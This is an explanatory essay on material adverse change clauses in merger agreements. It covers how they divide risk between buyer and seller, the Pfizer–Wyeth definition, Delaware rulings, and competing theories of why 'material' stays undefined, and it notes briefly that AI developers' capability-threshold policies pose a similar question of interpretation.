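# Material adverse change clauses as a precedent for deliberately vague binding commitments

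## The gap between signing and closing a merger

A material adverse change (MAC) clause in a merger agreement excuses the buyer from completing the purchase if the target, the company it has agreed to buy, gets substantially worse before the deal closes. Nearly all large American deals have one. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) cites an American Bar Association survey of acquisitions of public companies announced in 2008, in which 97 percent gave the buyer this right to walk away. Lawyers bargain over the clause harder than over almost anything except the price, yet they usually leave its central word, "material", undefined. When the drug company Pfizer agreed in January 2009 to buy its rival Wyeth for about $68 billion, the agreement defined a "material adverse effect" (MAE, the label most agreements and courts now use for the same idea) as anything that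 was, or would reasonably be expected to be, "materially adverse" to Wyeth's finances, assets and liabilities, business or operating results. This definition is circular, so nobody could tell from it whether a fall of a fifth in Wyeth's profits would let Pfizer leave.

The clause exists because a merger takes time. The parties commit to a price at signing, but the money and ownership don't change hands until closing, which Choi and Triantis say usually comes two to four months later. The target's shareholders generally have to vote, and a company with thousands of them needs time to call a meeting. Competition authorities also have to examine the deal. In the United States, the parties to a large merger file with the government under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and then wait, typically for 30 days, or for much longer if officials issue a "second request", a demand for documents that can take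 many months to satisfy. The buyer may also need to borrow, and banks that lend for acquisitions typically reserve the right to withdraw if the target suffers an MAE. Pfizer planned to pay Wyeth's shareholders with $22.5 billion in cash, $22.5 billion in bank debt and the rest in its own stock.

During these months the target's existing managers still run it. They decide whether to maintain the equipment, keep the best employees and hold on to customers, although the buyer will soon own the results. Once the buyer has committed to a fixed price, the seller's side has much less reason to spend money on any of this. It also knows more about the business than the buyer does. Due diligence, the buyer's inspection of the target before signing, reduces but does not eliminate this advantage, which often lasts until closing. A seller who knows that the business has lost value will still want to close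 at the old price and has no reason to tell the buyer.

Events outside managers' control can do as much harm as neglect. The media company USA Networks had agreed to buy National Leisure Group, a travel business, before the attacks of September 11, 2001. After the attacks, it sued in Delaware to end the deal, and the parties settled on a $20 million investment instead of the purchase. In 2007 the private equity firm Lone Star agreed to pay about $400 million for Accredited Home Lenders, a mortgage company. Accredited then disclosed in its annual filing that its auditors doubted it could stay in business. Lone Star claimed an MAE, and after some litigation it bought the company for $295 million. Both disputes settled, so no court decided whether an MAE had occurred, but each buyer got a different deal from the one it had signed.

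### What a merger agreement contains

Merger agreements follow a fairly standard structure. Coates (2015), in *M&A Contracts*, measured 120 agreements from 2007 and 2008, all for American targets. The largest part, averaging 39 percent of the words, consists of representations, which are statements of fact that each side makes about itself. Wyeth, for instance, represented that it held good title to its assets, was not in default on its contracts and was not a defendant in a civil or regulatory enforcement action. The next largest part consists of covenants, which are promises about what each side will do. The ordinary-course covenant, the seller's promise to run the business in its usual way until closing, matters most here. Other covenants oblige the parties to pursue regulatory approval and financing with "reasonable best efforts" or a similar standard of diligence.

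Closing conditions, which must be met before a party has to complete the deal, take up only 5 percent of the words. If one fails, the party it protects may refuse to close and in many cases may end the agreement. Some conditions require action by outsiders, such as a regulator's approval. Others refer to other parts of the contract. One standard condition, the "bring-down", requires the representations to be true both at signing and at closing, which makes them a test of whether the target's condition has worsened in between. Another requires the seller to have kept its covenants, usually "in all material respects".

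The MAE definition both qualifies the representations and provides a separate closing condition. Suppose a regulator brought a small enforcement action against Wyeth a month after signing. Wyeth's statement about such actions, true in January, would be false in February, and under a strict bring-down Pfizer could abandon a $68 billion purchase over it. To prevent this, the agreement counted an inaccuracy only if it had, or would reasonably be expected to have, a material adverse effect, alone or together with other inaccuracies. Separately, Pfizer did not have to close if anything that had happened since the end of 2007 amounted to an MAE. A collapse in Wyeth's business would have been enough, even if its statements about lawsuits and patents were all still true.

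Newspapers write mostly about the free-standing MAE condition, but MAE wording is far more often used to qualify representations. Coates found the wording in all of the 120 agreements, between two and 52 times in each and 24 times on average, and more than 90 percent of the appearances were qualifiers on representations. Each of those qualifiers narrows the buyer's exits, so the phrase protects sellers more often than it frees buyers. The single free-standing condition is still important because it can end the whole deal. In practice, a buyer that wants to leave will plead every ground it has. In *Akorn v. Fresenius*, the 2018 case in which a Delaware court first let a buyer out because of an MAE, the judge found that the conditions on representations, on covenants and on the absence of an MAE had all failed, according to *Analyzing Akorn* (Bookout and Micheletti, 2018).

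The remedies in the contract determine what happens to a buyer that refuses to close without a valid excuse. The seller may ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise itself instead of paying damages for breaking it. More than three quarters of the 2008 agreements in the bar association's survey entitled the seller to seek such an order. The parties may also agree on a reverse termination fee, which the buyer pays in order to leave. (The target pays the ordinary termination fee to the buyer.) Reverse fees typically came to between two and four percent of the price. Pfizer's was $4.5 billion, more than six percent, and Pfizer could leave by paying it only in certain circumstances. Cerberus, a private equity firm, agreed in 2007 to buy the equipment-rental company United Rentals for $5 billion. It later offered the agreed $100 million fee and left, and the Delaware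 court held that the seller could demand nothing more.

The fee and the MAC clause affect each other. A buyer has a stronger reason to claim an MAE when the fee is large, or when the contract has no paid exit, than when it can leave for a modest sum without spending money arguing about what "material" means. The private equity firm J.C. Flowers agreed to buy the student lender Sallie Mae in 2007, then claimed an MAE when the alternative was a $900 million fee, and the dispute was settled.

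### Vague terms and precise terms

Legal writers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, because only a driver's speed determines whether they broke it. A requirement to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard, and a judge applying it has to consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the road. In the classic economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers set the content before people act or whoever judges the act sets it afterwards. Contracts offer the same choice. "A 20 percent fall in annual revenue" is a precise term, while "a material adverse effect" is vague in the sense that applying it takes judgment about the circumstances.

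A revenue threshold, say a 20 percent drop, is only a proxy for the lasting value of the business, which is what the buyer cares about. A target that permanently loses 19 percent of its revenue passes the test, while one that loses 21 percent to a warehouse fire and recovers within the year fails it. A vague term can in principle sort these cases correctly, but only after lawyers, expert witnesses and a judge have gone through the evidence, and the judge may still get it wrong. Precise terms can also be expensive to enforce. Choi and Triantis give the example of a promise to keep information confidential, which a drafter can state exactly, but someone still has to establish whether a leak took place.

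Merger lawyers can write precise numerical limits. Wyeth, for example, promised Pfizer that before closing it would not buy a stake in any other business for more than $50 million, spend more than $200 million on such stakes in total, or hire anyone on a base salary of $215,000 or more. MAE conditions rarely contain numbers, although a few deals have come close. The agreement for the $2.65 billion purchase of Goodman Global required the target to have earned at least $255 million in 2007 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. After the 2001 attacks and again after the 2008 credit crisis, practitioners predicted that such thresholds would spread. Writing in 2010, Choi and Triantis saw little sign of this. Drafters had instead lengthened the list of events that do not count as an MAE, such as recessions and wars, and left the core phrase unchanged.

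### The Delaware Court of Chancery

If a term gets its meaning only after the event, it matters who decides that meaning. For large American mergers, it is usually a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, because many big companies are incorporated in Delaware and many merger agreements choose its law and courts. The court sits without a jury. Its few judges, a chancellor and several vice chancellors, constantly deal with corporate disputes and explain their decisions in long written opinions, which lawyers read when drafting later agreements. It is also a court of equity, so ordering people to do what they promised is an ordinary part of its work.

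A 2026 dispute shows how far such an order can go, though it did not involve a MAC clause. On July 29, 2025, Verisk Analytics, which sells data and software to insurers, agreed to buy AccuLynx, which makes software for roofing contractors, for $2.35 billion in cash. The two companies did not compete and expected little trouble from regulators, so they set an early "outside date" (the day after which either could call the deal off) of November 26, with one possible extension to December 26. A week after signing, a Verisk employee emailed ServiceTitan, a competitor of AccuLynx, that because of the acquisition Verisk would not pursue a deeper link between their products that the two had been discussing. ServiceTitan told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose staff came to suspect that Verisk would keep its best features for AccuLynx. They asked Verisk several times whether it had ever turned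 down a request for such a link, and Verisk wrongly answered that it had not. The FTC issued a second request in October and on December 24 insisted on full compliance, which Verisk's advisers thought could take 18 to 24 months. Two days later Verisk gave notice that it was ending the agreement.

The outcome depended on an undefined phrase. Neither party could terminate if its "willful conduct" had been the "primary cause" of an unmet closing condition. The agreement defined "willful breach" but not "willful conduct", and Verisk argued that "willful conduct" also implied blame. The trial judge, David (2026), disagreed in *Verisk Analytics, Inc. v. ExactLogix, Inc*. She reasoned that if the parties had meant something like a willful breach, they would have used the term they had defined. The looser phrase therefore covered any voluntary and intentional act, including sending the email. She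 found virtually no evidence that Verisk had wanted the deal to fail. It had met the FTC nearly 30 times and had spent close to $8 million on lawyers and document review. She still ordered Verisk to keep seeking clearance, to close if the FTC approves, and to pay AccuLynx $3.85 million in costs plus interest.

Vice Chancellor David heard the last arguments on August 3 and ruled on August 7. The law firm Paul Weiss cites those four days as a sign of how quickly Delaware can respond to important commercial disputes. But the suit had begun on January 7, and the full seven months was longer than the parties had allowed for the merger itself. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in October. *Delaware High Court Affirms Order for Verisk to Honor AccuLynx Merger Agreement* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Verisk said it would comply but could not guarantee a closing. The FTC still has to decide.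 A buyer that wrongly claims an MAE runs the same risk of having to go through with the purchase.

Companies that develop advanced AI have made similar promises. Several have published policies saying they will add safeguards, or stop, once a model reaches a loosely described level of ability (a capability threshold), and some laws now require developers to follow the policies they publish. Someone will have to decide whether a model has reached such a threshold, and judges in merger cases have decided similar questions for decades.

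## How the clause divides risk between buyer and seller

Either the buyer or the seller must bear the risk of bad news between signing and closing. Their lawyers negotiate which risks each side bears and write the result into the definition of an MAE.

### The Wyeth definition, phrase by phrase

Pfizer and Wyeth's *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2009) contains a fairly ordinary definition, with a general rule of about 50 words followed by more than 350 words of exceptions. The rule begins with eight near-synonyms, such as "effect", "event", "development" and "change", so that no one can argue that a problem is the wrong sort of thing to count.

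Under the next words, an event counts if it "is or would be reasonably expected to be" materially adverse, so Pfizer would not have had to wait for the damage to appear in Wyeth's accounts. The failure of an important drug trial might have been enough, even if the lost sales were years away. Drafters choose the verb carefully, and *A Legal-Usage Analysis of “Material Adverse Change” Provisions* (Adams, 2004) compares the options. "Will" requires certainty that the harm is coming, while "could" covers even a remote possibility of it. "Would reasonably be expected to" falls between them, and Adams takes it to mean that a reasonable person would think the harm more likely than not.

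Courts may ignore such distinctions. In *The Economics of Deal Risk*, Miller (2009) gives the example of Tyson Foods, which tried in 2001 to abandon its purchase of the meat processor IBP. Their agreement used the buyer-friendly "could", but the judge asked only whether IBP had suffered an MAE. He called the case close. Miller thinks Tyson should have won, because if the question was that close, someone could reasonably have expected an MAE.

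The words "materially adverse" come next, unexplained. Miller examined 353 agreements that companies filed with the American securities regulator between July 2007 and June 2008, and nearly all of them had this structure and left the central phrase undefined. The agreements do specify which aspects of the target matter. Of the definitions in his sample, 98 percent mentioned the target's financial condition, 91 percent its business and 85 percent its results of operations. Only 19 percent mentioned its "prospects", a word that buyers like because it covers expected performance as well as results. Wyeth's definition left it out. The definition also applied to Wyeth and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so a disaster at one subsidiary would have counted only if it was serious for the entire group.

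Eight exceptions follow. Four cover events outside Wyeth: changes in the economy, markets or politics; changes in the drug and biotechnology industry; changes in law or accounting rules; and war or terrorism. Under the disproportionate-effect rule, each of these four applies only "to the extent" that the event does not hurt Wyeth disproportionately compared with others in its industry.

The other four exceptions had no such limit. Pfizer could not rely on harm from the announcement of the merger, including the loss of customers or employees, or on anything Wyeth did because the agreement required it. Nor could it rely on a missed forecast or a fall in Wyeth's share price, although the cause of either might still count. Wyeth bore the risk of everything outside the list. The list didn't mention natural disasters or pandemics, so a hurricane that destroyed a Wyeth factory, for example, would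 have counted towards an MAE.

### A fall in prices across the industry

Suppose that after Pfizer and Wyeth signed their merger agreement, large insurers had forced down drug prices. A typical drug company's annual profit would have fallen by 15 percent, but Wyeth's would have fallen by 30 percent because it sold more of the affected drugs, and Pfizer would have wanted to back out of the deal.

Pfizer would have to show that a 30 percent fall in prices is materially adverse to Wyeth as a whole. The agreement doesn't say how large a loss is material, so a judge would have to consider how long the low prices might last and how much of the business they affect. If the harm is not material, Pfizer must close the deal, whether or not an exception applies.

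If the loss is material, Wyeth would point to the exception for changes in the industry, which plainly covers a general fall in drug prices. That exception would have decided the dispute in Wyeth's favor if Wyeth had lost the same 15 percent as everyone else. It would also have done so if every company, including Wyeth, had lost 60 percent, and Pfizer would then have had to pay $68 billion for a company worth far less.

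Because Wyeth did twice as badly as its peers, Pfizer would invoke the disproportionate-effect rule, and the parties would then dispute which companies count as peers. The agreement refers to "other participants" in the industry without saying whether that means all of them, the largest, or the ones with similar products. Wyeth also sold consumer and animal-health products, which makes the choice harder. If its closest competitors had lost 30 percent too, Wyeth could argue that the effect on it was not disproportionate.

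Even if Pfizer won that argument, the parties could disagree about how much of the loss counts under the definition. Pfizer would want to count all 30 points. The words "to the extent" suggest that only the 15 points beyond the industry's own loss should count, and the judge would then have to decide whether a 15-point loss is material. If some customers had left because they disliked the merger, Pfizer would also have to subtract those losses, however badly they hurt Wyeth.

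### Gilson and Schwartz on moral hazard

In *Understanding MACs*, Gilson and Schwartz (2004) use moral hazard to explain why a buyer would agree to bear the risk of a recession but not of a failed product. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, and a seller with a fixed cash price is in that position until closing.

Suppose $20 million in bonuses would halve the chance that key scientists leave, from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that their departure would cost the company $1 billion. The bonuses would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, so they are worth paying, but a seller guaranteed its price gains nothing by paying them. If the scientists' departure would let the buyer walk away, the seller bears the $1 billion loss itself and has a reason to pay the bonuses. In general, the seller should keep investing until another dollar prevents only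 a dollar of expected loss. Without a MAC clause, it will stop well before that point.

Gilson and Schwartz think it would cost too much to write a complete list of the steps the seller should take, such as preparing to combine the two companies' products, keeping employees from leaving and reassuring customers. The MAC clause avoids the need for such a list by attaching a consequence to a bad result, whatever the seller did or failed to do.

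This reasoning does not apply to a recession, which the seller can't prevent. Gilson and Schwartz assign such outside risks to the buyer because the buyer will own the company when most of the effects occur and can plan a response across both businesses. The exceptions also address moral hazard on the buyer's side, since without them a buyer could use a recession to back out of a deal with a seller that had done everything right.

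Many practitioners had a simpler explanation. A target's shareholders can usually vote down a merger if a better offer arrives, so the seller benefits from good news, and it seems fair for the seller to bear the risk of bad news too. Gilson and Schwartz object that this would put every downward risk on the seller, including the risk of a recession, which many agreements put on the buyer. Miller adds that the premise fails when a parent company sells a wholly owned subsidiary. The parent has no shareholder vote to fall back on and cannot take a better offer, yet the buyer almost always gets a MAC clause. Bank of America had one when it agreed in 2007 to buy the American business of the Dutch bank ABN Amro.

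Gilson and Schwartz also examined a sample of merger contracts. In their working paper, they called the results preliminary but consistent with the theory, and they dropped the word "preliminary" in the journal version of *Understanding MACs*. Consistency is a fairly weak test, since exceptions for recessions and wars would also fit other theories. Miller's larger sample allows a stricter test.

### Miller's objections and his alternative

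Miller agrees that sellers should bear the ordinary risks of their own businesses, but he thinks Gilson and Schwartz give the wrong reason. His counts contradict their theory on the investments they emphasize. In 79 percent of the cash deals, an exception covered harm from the merger's announcement, so the buyer bore the loss of worried employees and customers, whereas their theory would place that loss on the seller.

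He doubts that the clause would work even in the remaining 21 percent. A court compares the target at closing with the target at signing, not with what it might have become if its managers had prepared better for the merger. The ordinary-course covenant already covers neglect, at a much lower threshold. Doubling the pay of most senior employees would break the usual covenants and let the buyer out of the deal, but it would fall far short of an MAE.

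Miller also argues that a seller gains nothing by neglecting the business, because the covenants stop it from paying out the money it saves, and the buyer receives that money at closing. This answers the worry about spending better than the worry about effort, because managers who stop chasing customers save themselves work that the buyer can't recover. Miller replies that most of these managers will soon work for the buyer and that the rest have reputations to protect.

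His most damaging evidence comes from mergers in which the buyer pays partly or wholly in its own stock. The target's shareholders then own part of the buyer, so each side worries about the other's health. Of the 139 such deals that had a definition for each party, 98 percent used matching definitions. Pfizer paid for Wyeth partly in stock, and their agreement defines a material adverse change for Pfizer in almost the same words as for Wyeth. Each company therefore bears the other's recession risk until closing. If Gilson and Schwartz were right, each would have to be better at handling the other's risks than its own. Miller calls this absurd in the case of Bank of America, worth more than $170 billion, and Countrywide Financial, a troubled mortgage lender worth less than $5 billion.

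He replaces the division between inside and outside risks with four categories. Systematic risks, such as recessions, affect companies generally and are beyond either party's control. Indicator risks are signs of trouble, such as a missed forecast, that don't themselves reduce the target's value. Agreement risks come from the merger. Business risks are all the others, including defective products, lawsuits and new competitors. The table shows the Wyeth definition beside the share of all 492 definitions in his sample that contained each exception.

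| Excepted event | Miller's category | Definitions with the exception | With the disproportionate-effect rule | Wyeth definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Systematic | 71% | 47% | Yes, with the rule |
| Industry | Systematic | 68% | 53% | Yes, with the rule |
| Law | Systematic | 61% | 25% | Yes, with the rule |
| Accounting rules | Systematic | 59% | 20% | Yes, with the rule |
| War | Systematic | 55% | 30% | Yes, with the rule |
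| Terrorism | Systematic | 54% | 29% | Yes, with the rule |
| Financial markets | Systematic | 51% | 33% | Yes, with the rule |
| Politics | Systematic | 38% | 25% | Yes, with the rule |
| Natural disasters | Systematic | 24% | 14% | No |
| Fall in share price | Indicator | 28% | n/a | Yes |
| Missed analysts' estimates | Indicator | 25% | n/a | Yes |
| Missed internal forecasts | Indicator | 24% | n/a | Yes |
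| Announcement of the merger | Agreement | 75% | n/a | Yes |

Miller explains the pattern by the damage an accusation can do. When a buyer announces that its target has suffered an MAE, everyone knows the buyer has seen the target's private records, so lenders, suppliers and employees may take fright. A lawsuit can also make embarrassing documents public. In 2005 the directors of Guidant, a maker of medical devices, accepted a lower price from Johnson & Johnson partly because they feared what a court fight would do to the company. An exception for recessions keeps this harm from adding to that of the recession itself, because the buyer has no reason to make the accusation if a recession cannot count as an MAE.

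He uses invented figures to explain why the seller still bears business risks. Suppose an event has a one in ten chance of happening. If it happened, the target would lose $2 billion if the buyer publicly declared an MAE and left, while the buyer would lose only $1 billion if it had to complete the purchase. The expected loss is therefore $200 million for the target and $100 million for the buyer, so the buyer should take the risk if nobody can prevent the event. If the target can prevent it for $10 million and the buyer can't, the target should take the risk, because it will then spend the $10 million. The target can usually prevent a product defect in this way, but not a recession.

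The two theories therefore predict different clauses. Gilson and Schwartz expect buyers to take outside risks generally and sellers to bear the disruption that a merger causes, but in Miller's data buyers usually bear that disruption. Miller expects the exceptions to vary with how exposed a company is and how much an accusation would hurt it, which fits the gap between the 71 percent of definitions that excepted the economy and the 24 percent that excepted natural disasters. His account is also harder to refute, because he did not measure exposure deal by deal and almost any mixture of exceptions would fit it.

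The disproportionate-effect rule fits Gilson and Schwartz's account better. If the target does much worse than its competitors in a recession, the seller's own decisions may be part of the cause, and the rule makes the seller responsible for that difference. But the rule also restores a reason for the buyer to accuse the target in public, and Miller says the exceptions exist to remove that reason. An exception for changes in the economy appeared in 81 percent of cash deals, and about three quarters of those deals added the rule.

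### The growth of the exceptions

The lists of exceptions were already getting longer when Miller took his sample. The finance researchers David Denis and Antonio Macias counted the exceptions in 755 deals from 1998 to 2005, and Denis later added a smaller sample. Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals*, an interview with Denis, gives the figures year by year.

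| Year | Deals | Deals with any exception | Average number of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 159 | 60.4% | 2.8 |
| 1999 | 162 | 61.1% | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 119 | 75.6% | 3.8 |
| 2001 | 96 | 85.4% | 4.4 |
| 2002 | 44 | 90.9% | 5.4 |
| 2003 | 61 | 93.4% | 5.3 |
| 2004 | 70 | 91.4% | 6.0 |
| 2005 | 44 | 97.7% | 7.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 100% | 7.8 |
| 2011 | 10 | 100% | 8.6 |
| 2012 | 11 | 100% | 8.5 |
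| 2013 | 16 | 100% | 7.8 |
| 2014 | 18 | 100% | 8.6 |
| 2015 | 19 | 100% | 9.7 |
| 2016 | 17 | 100% | 10.1 |
| 2017 | 10 | 100% | 9.4 |
| 2018 | 10 | 100% | 10.3 |
| 2019 | 10 | 100% | 10.5 |

The later sample is too small for year-to-year changes to mean much. Counting exceptions can also exaggerate the change, because splitting "war and terrorism" into two items moves no extra risk to the buyer. Still, in 1998 two deals in five had no exceptions, and by 2019 the average deal had more than ten.

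In *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2024), Thomas, a law professor who previously ran a clinic on business transactions, argues that lawyers waste most of the effort they put into this wording. An exception matters in court only if the harm is materially adverse, and Delaware judges have set that bar so high that they seldom reach the exceptions. In a 2023 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Thomas wrote that the average definition had nearly tripled in length over two decades. At the time, he counted one Delaware case in which a buyer had proved an MAE, and he thought its facts so extreme that no realistic change in the wording would have altered the result.

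Buyers obtain lower prices by claiming an MAE, but Thomas attributes this to the presence of the clause, because the accusation hurts the target whatever the exceptions say. The vagueness of "material" also makes it hard for a seller to have a weak claim thrown out before trial, because so many facts bear on the question. Haggling over exceptions takes time and sours the negotiation by making both sides dwell on failure. It also uses up bargaining power, since a party that gives way on an exception could have asked for something more useful in return. A long list of specific risks may lead a judge to read the exceptions more narrowly than the drafters intended. Thomas recommends that the parties adopt a standard definition, such as the one in the American Bar Association's model merger agreement, and deal with known risks elsewhere in the contract.

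His argument is strongest for trials in Delaware. In Tennessee in 2007, exceptions decided a dispute over the $1.5 billion sale of Genesco, a shoe retailer, to its competitor Finish Line. Genesco's earnings had fallen sharply, but the agreement made an exception for general economic conditions, and the court ordered Finish Line to complete the purchase. Denis and Macias also found fewer renegotiations in deals with more exceptions, which counts against the view that the wording has no effect outside court, though the parties to those deals may have differed in other ways.

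Even if the extra wording is worth its cost, nearly all of it deals with causes, and how severe a change must be still depends on the word "material". The exceptions also use vague terms for size, such as "disproportionate". The 2007 Sallie Mae agreement excepted changes in the law, but not new student-loan legislation that was "more adverse" than proposals the company had already disclosed. When the buyers tried to withdraw, the parties disagreed about whether the new law had to be materially worse than those proposals or only somewhat worse. *A New Approach to MACs* (2021), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports Miller's suggestion that courts treat an MAE as a material reduction in the company's value under the accepted principles of corporate finance. Judges would then know what to measure, but not how large a reduction is material.

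Parties can still dispute a definition that includes a number. Adams describes an agreement between Great Lakes Chemical and the drug company Pharmacia that defined an MAE as a negative effect of $6.5 million or more. The two companies ended up in court. Pharmacia, the seller, had promised that there had been no "change in the business" with such an effect, and it argued that this covered only problems inside the company it was selling, not changes in the market. The judge refused to decide the case without a trial but said that Pharmacia might win on that argument.

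## Drafting costs, bargaining and habit as reasons for leaving the trigger undefined

Merger lawyers negotiate long lists of exceptions to an MAE and set exact dollar limits elsewhere in the same agreement, so they could put a number on "material". Scholars have proposed several reasons why they don't, most of which apply to business contracts generally.

### The cost of drafting

The standard explanation is that a vague term saves money. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, divide the cost of a contract between a front end, where the parties negotiate and write it, and a back end, where someone enforces it. A vague term costs less to write and more to enforce, because the court first has to decide which facts are relevant and how much weight to give each. But the parties pay the enforcement cost only for events that happen, and they may avoid it if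 they settle.

Suppose that agreeing on a precise definition of an MAE would cost two companies $1 million in fees and delay, while a vague one would lead to a lawsuit costing $30 million in one deal out of a hundred. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $300,000, so they should leave the term vague. If one deal in twenty led to the lawsuit, its expected cost would be $1.5 million, and they should write the definition.

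A judge also knows how events turned out. Scott and Triantis expect parties to use vaguer terms the more the right measure depends on how the future turns out. The Wyeth agreement fits this fairly well. A $50 million limit on buying stakes in other businesses makes sense in most circumstances, but a 20 percent fall in earnings may be trivial or disastrous depending on its cause.

This explanation is weak because a numerical trigger is easy to write. Choi and Triantis point out that the parties could use the target's share price or its published accounts, and could correct for a general downturn with an industry index. In a deal worth billions, writing such a test costs almost nothing compared with a trial. A few parties have used numerical triggers. In 2004 a Texas court applied a definition with a $50,000 threshold and found a material adverse change because the future income from one lost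 customer came to at least that much.

A defender of the theory can answer that agreeing on the number is the expensive part. Choi and Triantis quote partners at the law firm Fried Frank, who thought that parties avoided clearer standards because they foresaw "a difficult and, perhaps, unsuccessful effort to agree" on, say, a 15 percent drop in quarterly earnings. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the cost of reading a contract matters as much as the cost of writing it, since each side has to decide how closely to examine whatever the other proposes. That cost could deter parties from using a complicated formula tied to an industry index, but hardly from using a bare percentage.

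But lawyers don't behave as if they were trying to save money. Hill (2009), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Lawsuit*, observes that nobody in real negotiations seems to be sparing any expense, and that contracts often deal with remote events while leaving more likely ones open. The MAE definition, for example, usually covers war and terrorism but not how large a fall in earnings must be to qualify, though such falls are much more common.

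Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, doubts that anyone weighs drafting costs against enforcement costs at all. At signing, a lawyer would have to predict which disputes might arise, how likely each one is, when it would happen and what it would cost to resolve. Thomas checked some of the most common drafting textbooks, and none tells lawyers to make this comparison. Lawyers might still end up with economical terms by copying whatever had worked before, but the explanation would then be habit.

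### Advisers and standard forms

The people who negotiate a merger don't bear all its costs. Investment bankers often earn their fee only if the parties sign, although they may lose some of it if the deal later collapses. A manager may have moved to another company before any dispute begins. So they have some reason to avoid a hard question that could stop the deal, and a vague phrase lets each side believe it got what it wanted. Choi and Triantis doubt that this explains the largest mergers, in which clients presumably supervise their advisers closely and a lawyer's reputation would suffer if a vague clause led to an expensive defeat.

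Conformity may matter more. A lawyer who replaces the usual words creates extra work immediately, because everyone has to figure out what the new ones mean. The benefit comes only if there is a dispute, and by then the client may not credit the lawyer for it, so it is safer to use the same phrase as everyone else. Thomas cites a 2017 study of public-company merger agreements by Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns, who found "haphazard and inconsistent lawyering" and doubted that lawyers tailor these documents to their clients' needs.

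Still, lawyers do change the MAE definition, sometimes quickly. The law firm Nixon Peabody found the words "would reasonably be expected to" in 52 percent of the agreements in one annual survey and in only 15 percent the next year. Higbee, Jennejohn and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Price or Price the Fix?*, test this more carefully with nearly 2,000 merger agreements. In large deals, executives usually settle the price first and leave the other terms to the lawyers. A 2013 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, *SIGA v. PharmAthene*, strengthened this practice by allowing damages for the full value of the lost deal against a party that reopened the price in bad faith. Higbee and colleagues reasoned that lawyers would then work harder on the other terms, because the other side could no longer take back any gain by changing the price. They compared Delaware deals with deals governed by other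 law, before and after the decision, and found that the wording of MAE clauses became more varied in Delaware.

Lawyers who only copied old forms would not have responded in this way. But the added variety could be entirely in the exceptions. Thomas, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the words "material adverse effect" the one part of the definition that parties never change. Habit could explain why those words survive, but not why lawyers who readily revise the rest of the clause leave them alone.

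Some drafters think the vagueness is a fault. In Adams Drafting's *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, Kenneth Adams accepts vague terms only when the drafter can't be specific, because disputes over them require an expensive inquiry into the circumstances. As evidence of the expense, he cites the length of the 246-page *Akorn* opinion. He also complains that "material" can mean either important enough to affect a decision, as in "material adverse change", or merely more than trivial. The judge in *Akorn* adopted a similar distinction when he read "in all material respects" as excluding only small and nitpicky failures. A lawyer who uses the word out of habit may therefore set two very different thresholds in one contract. A reader of the post objected that a drafter who could be specific may rightly choose to be vague if that serves the client. Adams's rule is also hard to apply to an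 MAE, because the parties can be specific about earnings but not about the lasting value of the business.

### What a request for precision reveals

The economist Kathryn Spier showed in 1992 that asking for a more complete contract can send a bad signal. Someone who wants a detailed prenuptial agreement may seem to expect a divorce. A seller who asks to define exactly what would let the buyer withdraw may appear to know about coming trouble, or to be quick to sue. The buyer might then lower its offer or abandon the talks, so even sellers with nothing to hide would keep quiet. Once all sellers do, buyers can learn nothing from their silence, and every deal still carries the extra litigation cost of a vague term.

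Choi and Triantis doubt that this is the full explanation, because parties openly negotiate the reverse termination fee, which matters only if the deal fails, and state it to the dollar. They concede that discussing why a deal might fail may be more awkward than discussing what would happen afterwards. But parties discuss the possible causes too, since every exception in an MAE definition names something that could go wrong.

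A seller might still reveal more by bargaining over a number than by bargaining over an exception. Asking for an exception for wars discloses nothing about the seller's own business, but a seller who rejects a threshold of a 20 percent fall in earnings and holds out for 30 percent gives the buyer a good reason to worry about the next quarter. This narrower argument would explain why parties are precise about the fee and vague about the trigger, but it is only a conjecture.

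### Leverage in later bargaining

Steven Davidoff, a law professor who wrote the "Deal Professor" column for *The New York Times*, argued that parties avoid dollar figures to keep bargaining leverage. If the target's business declines, the buyer can claim an MAE to push the price down, and the seller can reply that the decline isn't material. With a dollar threshold, they could check the accounts. Without one, neither can be sure of winning, because there are so few court decisions to guide them, so they typically settle at a lower price. The settlement produces no court decision, which leaves the next buyer and seller just as uncertain.

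Choi and Triantis call this argument "somewhat confused". Leverage is relative, so anything a vague clause adds to the buyer's share in a later renegotiation comes out of the seller's. Both sides could want the clause for this reason only if at least one of them was wrong about who would benefit, which would be surprising among experienced companies with expensive lawyers.

In practice, the buyer seems to benefit. Zhou argues in *Material Adverse Effects as Buyer-Friendly Standard* that commentators focus too much on the difficulty of proving an MAE at trial, and that the same legal standard helps a buyer drag out a lawsuit and so press the seller to settle. This leverage can explain why buyers like the vague term, but not why sellers accept it, unless buyers compensate them in some other way.

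Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggest how vagueness could make later bargaining easier. In their theory, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. Suppose an agreement set the threshold at a 20 percent fall in earnings, and earnings then fell by 18 percent with worse to come. The seller would feel entitled to the full price, and might refuse a compromise it would have accepted if the contract had no number. The two economists show that leaving an event out of a contract can be better than specifying it if the parties agree on a reasonable division of the gains. That condition may not hold in a merger dispute, where the buyer has often publicly accused the target.

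### Relationships between companies and inside them

Hill thinks that loose drafting discourages lawsuits because an ambiguous contract gives each side grounds to sue, so a party that goes to court can expect a countersuit. A buyer that claims an MAE, for example, may have to answer a claim that it failed to use its "reasonable best efforts" to complete the deal. This risk gives both sides reason to resolve problems privately and to follow the norms of deal negotiators, who dislike litigation anyway. The argument seems most persuasive for companies that expect to keep working together. When a buyer acquires a public company for cash, there is less of a relationship to protect because the target's shareholders are paid and leave.

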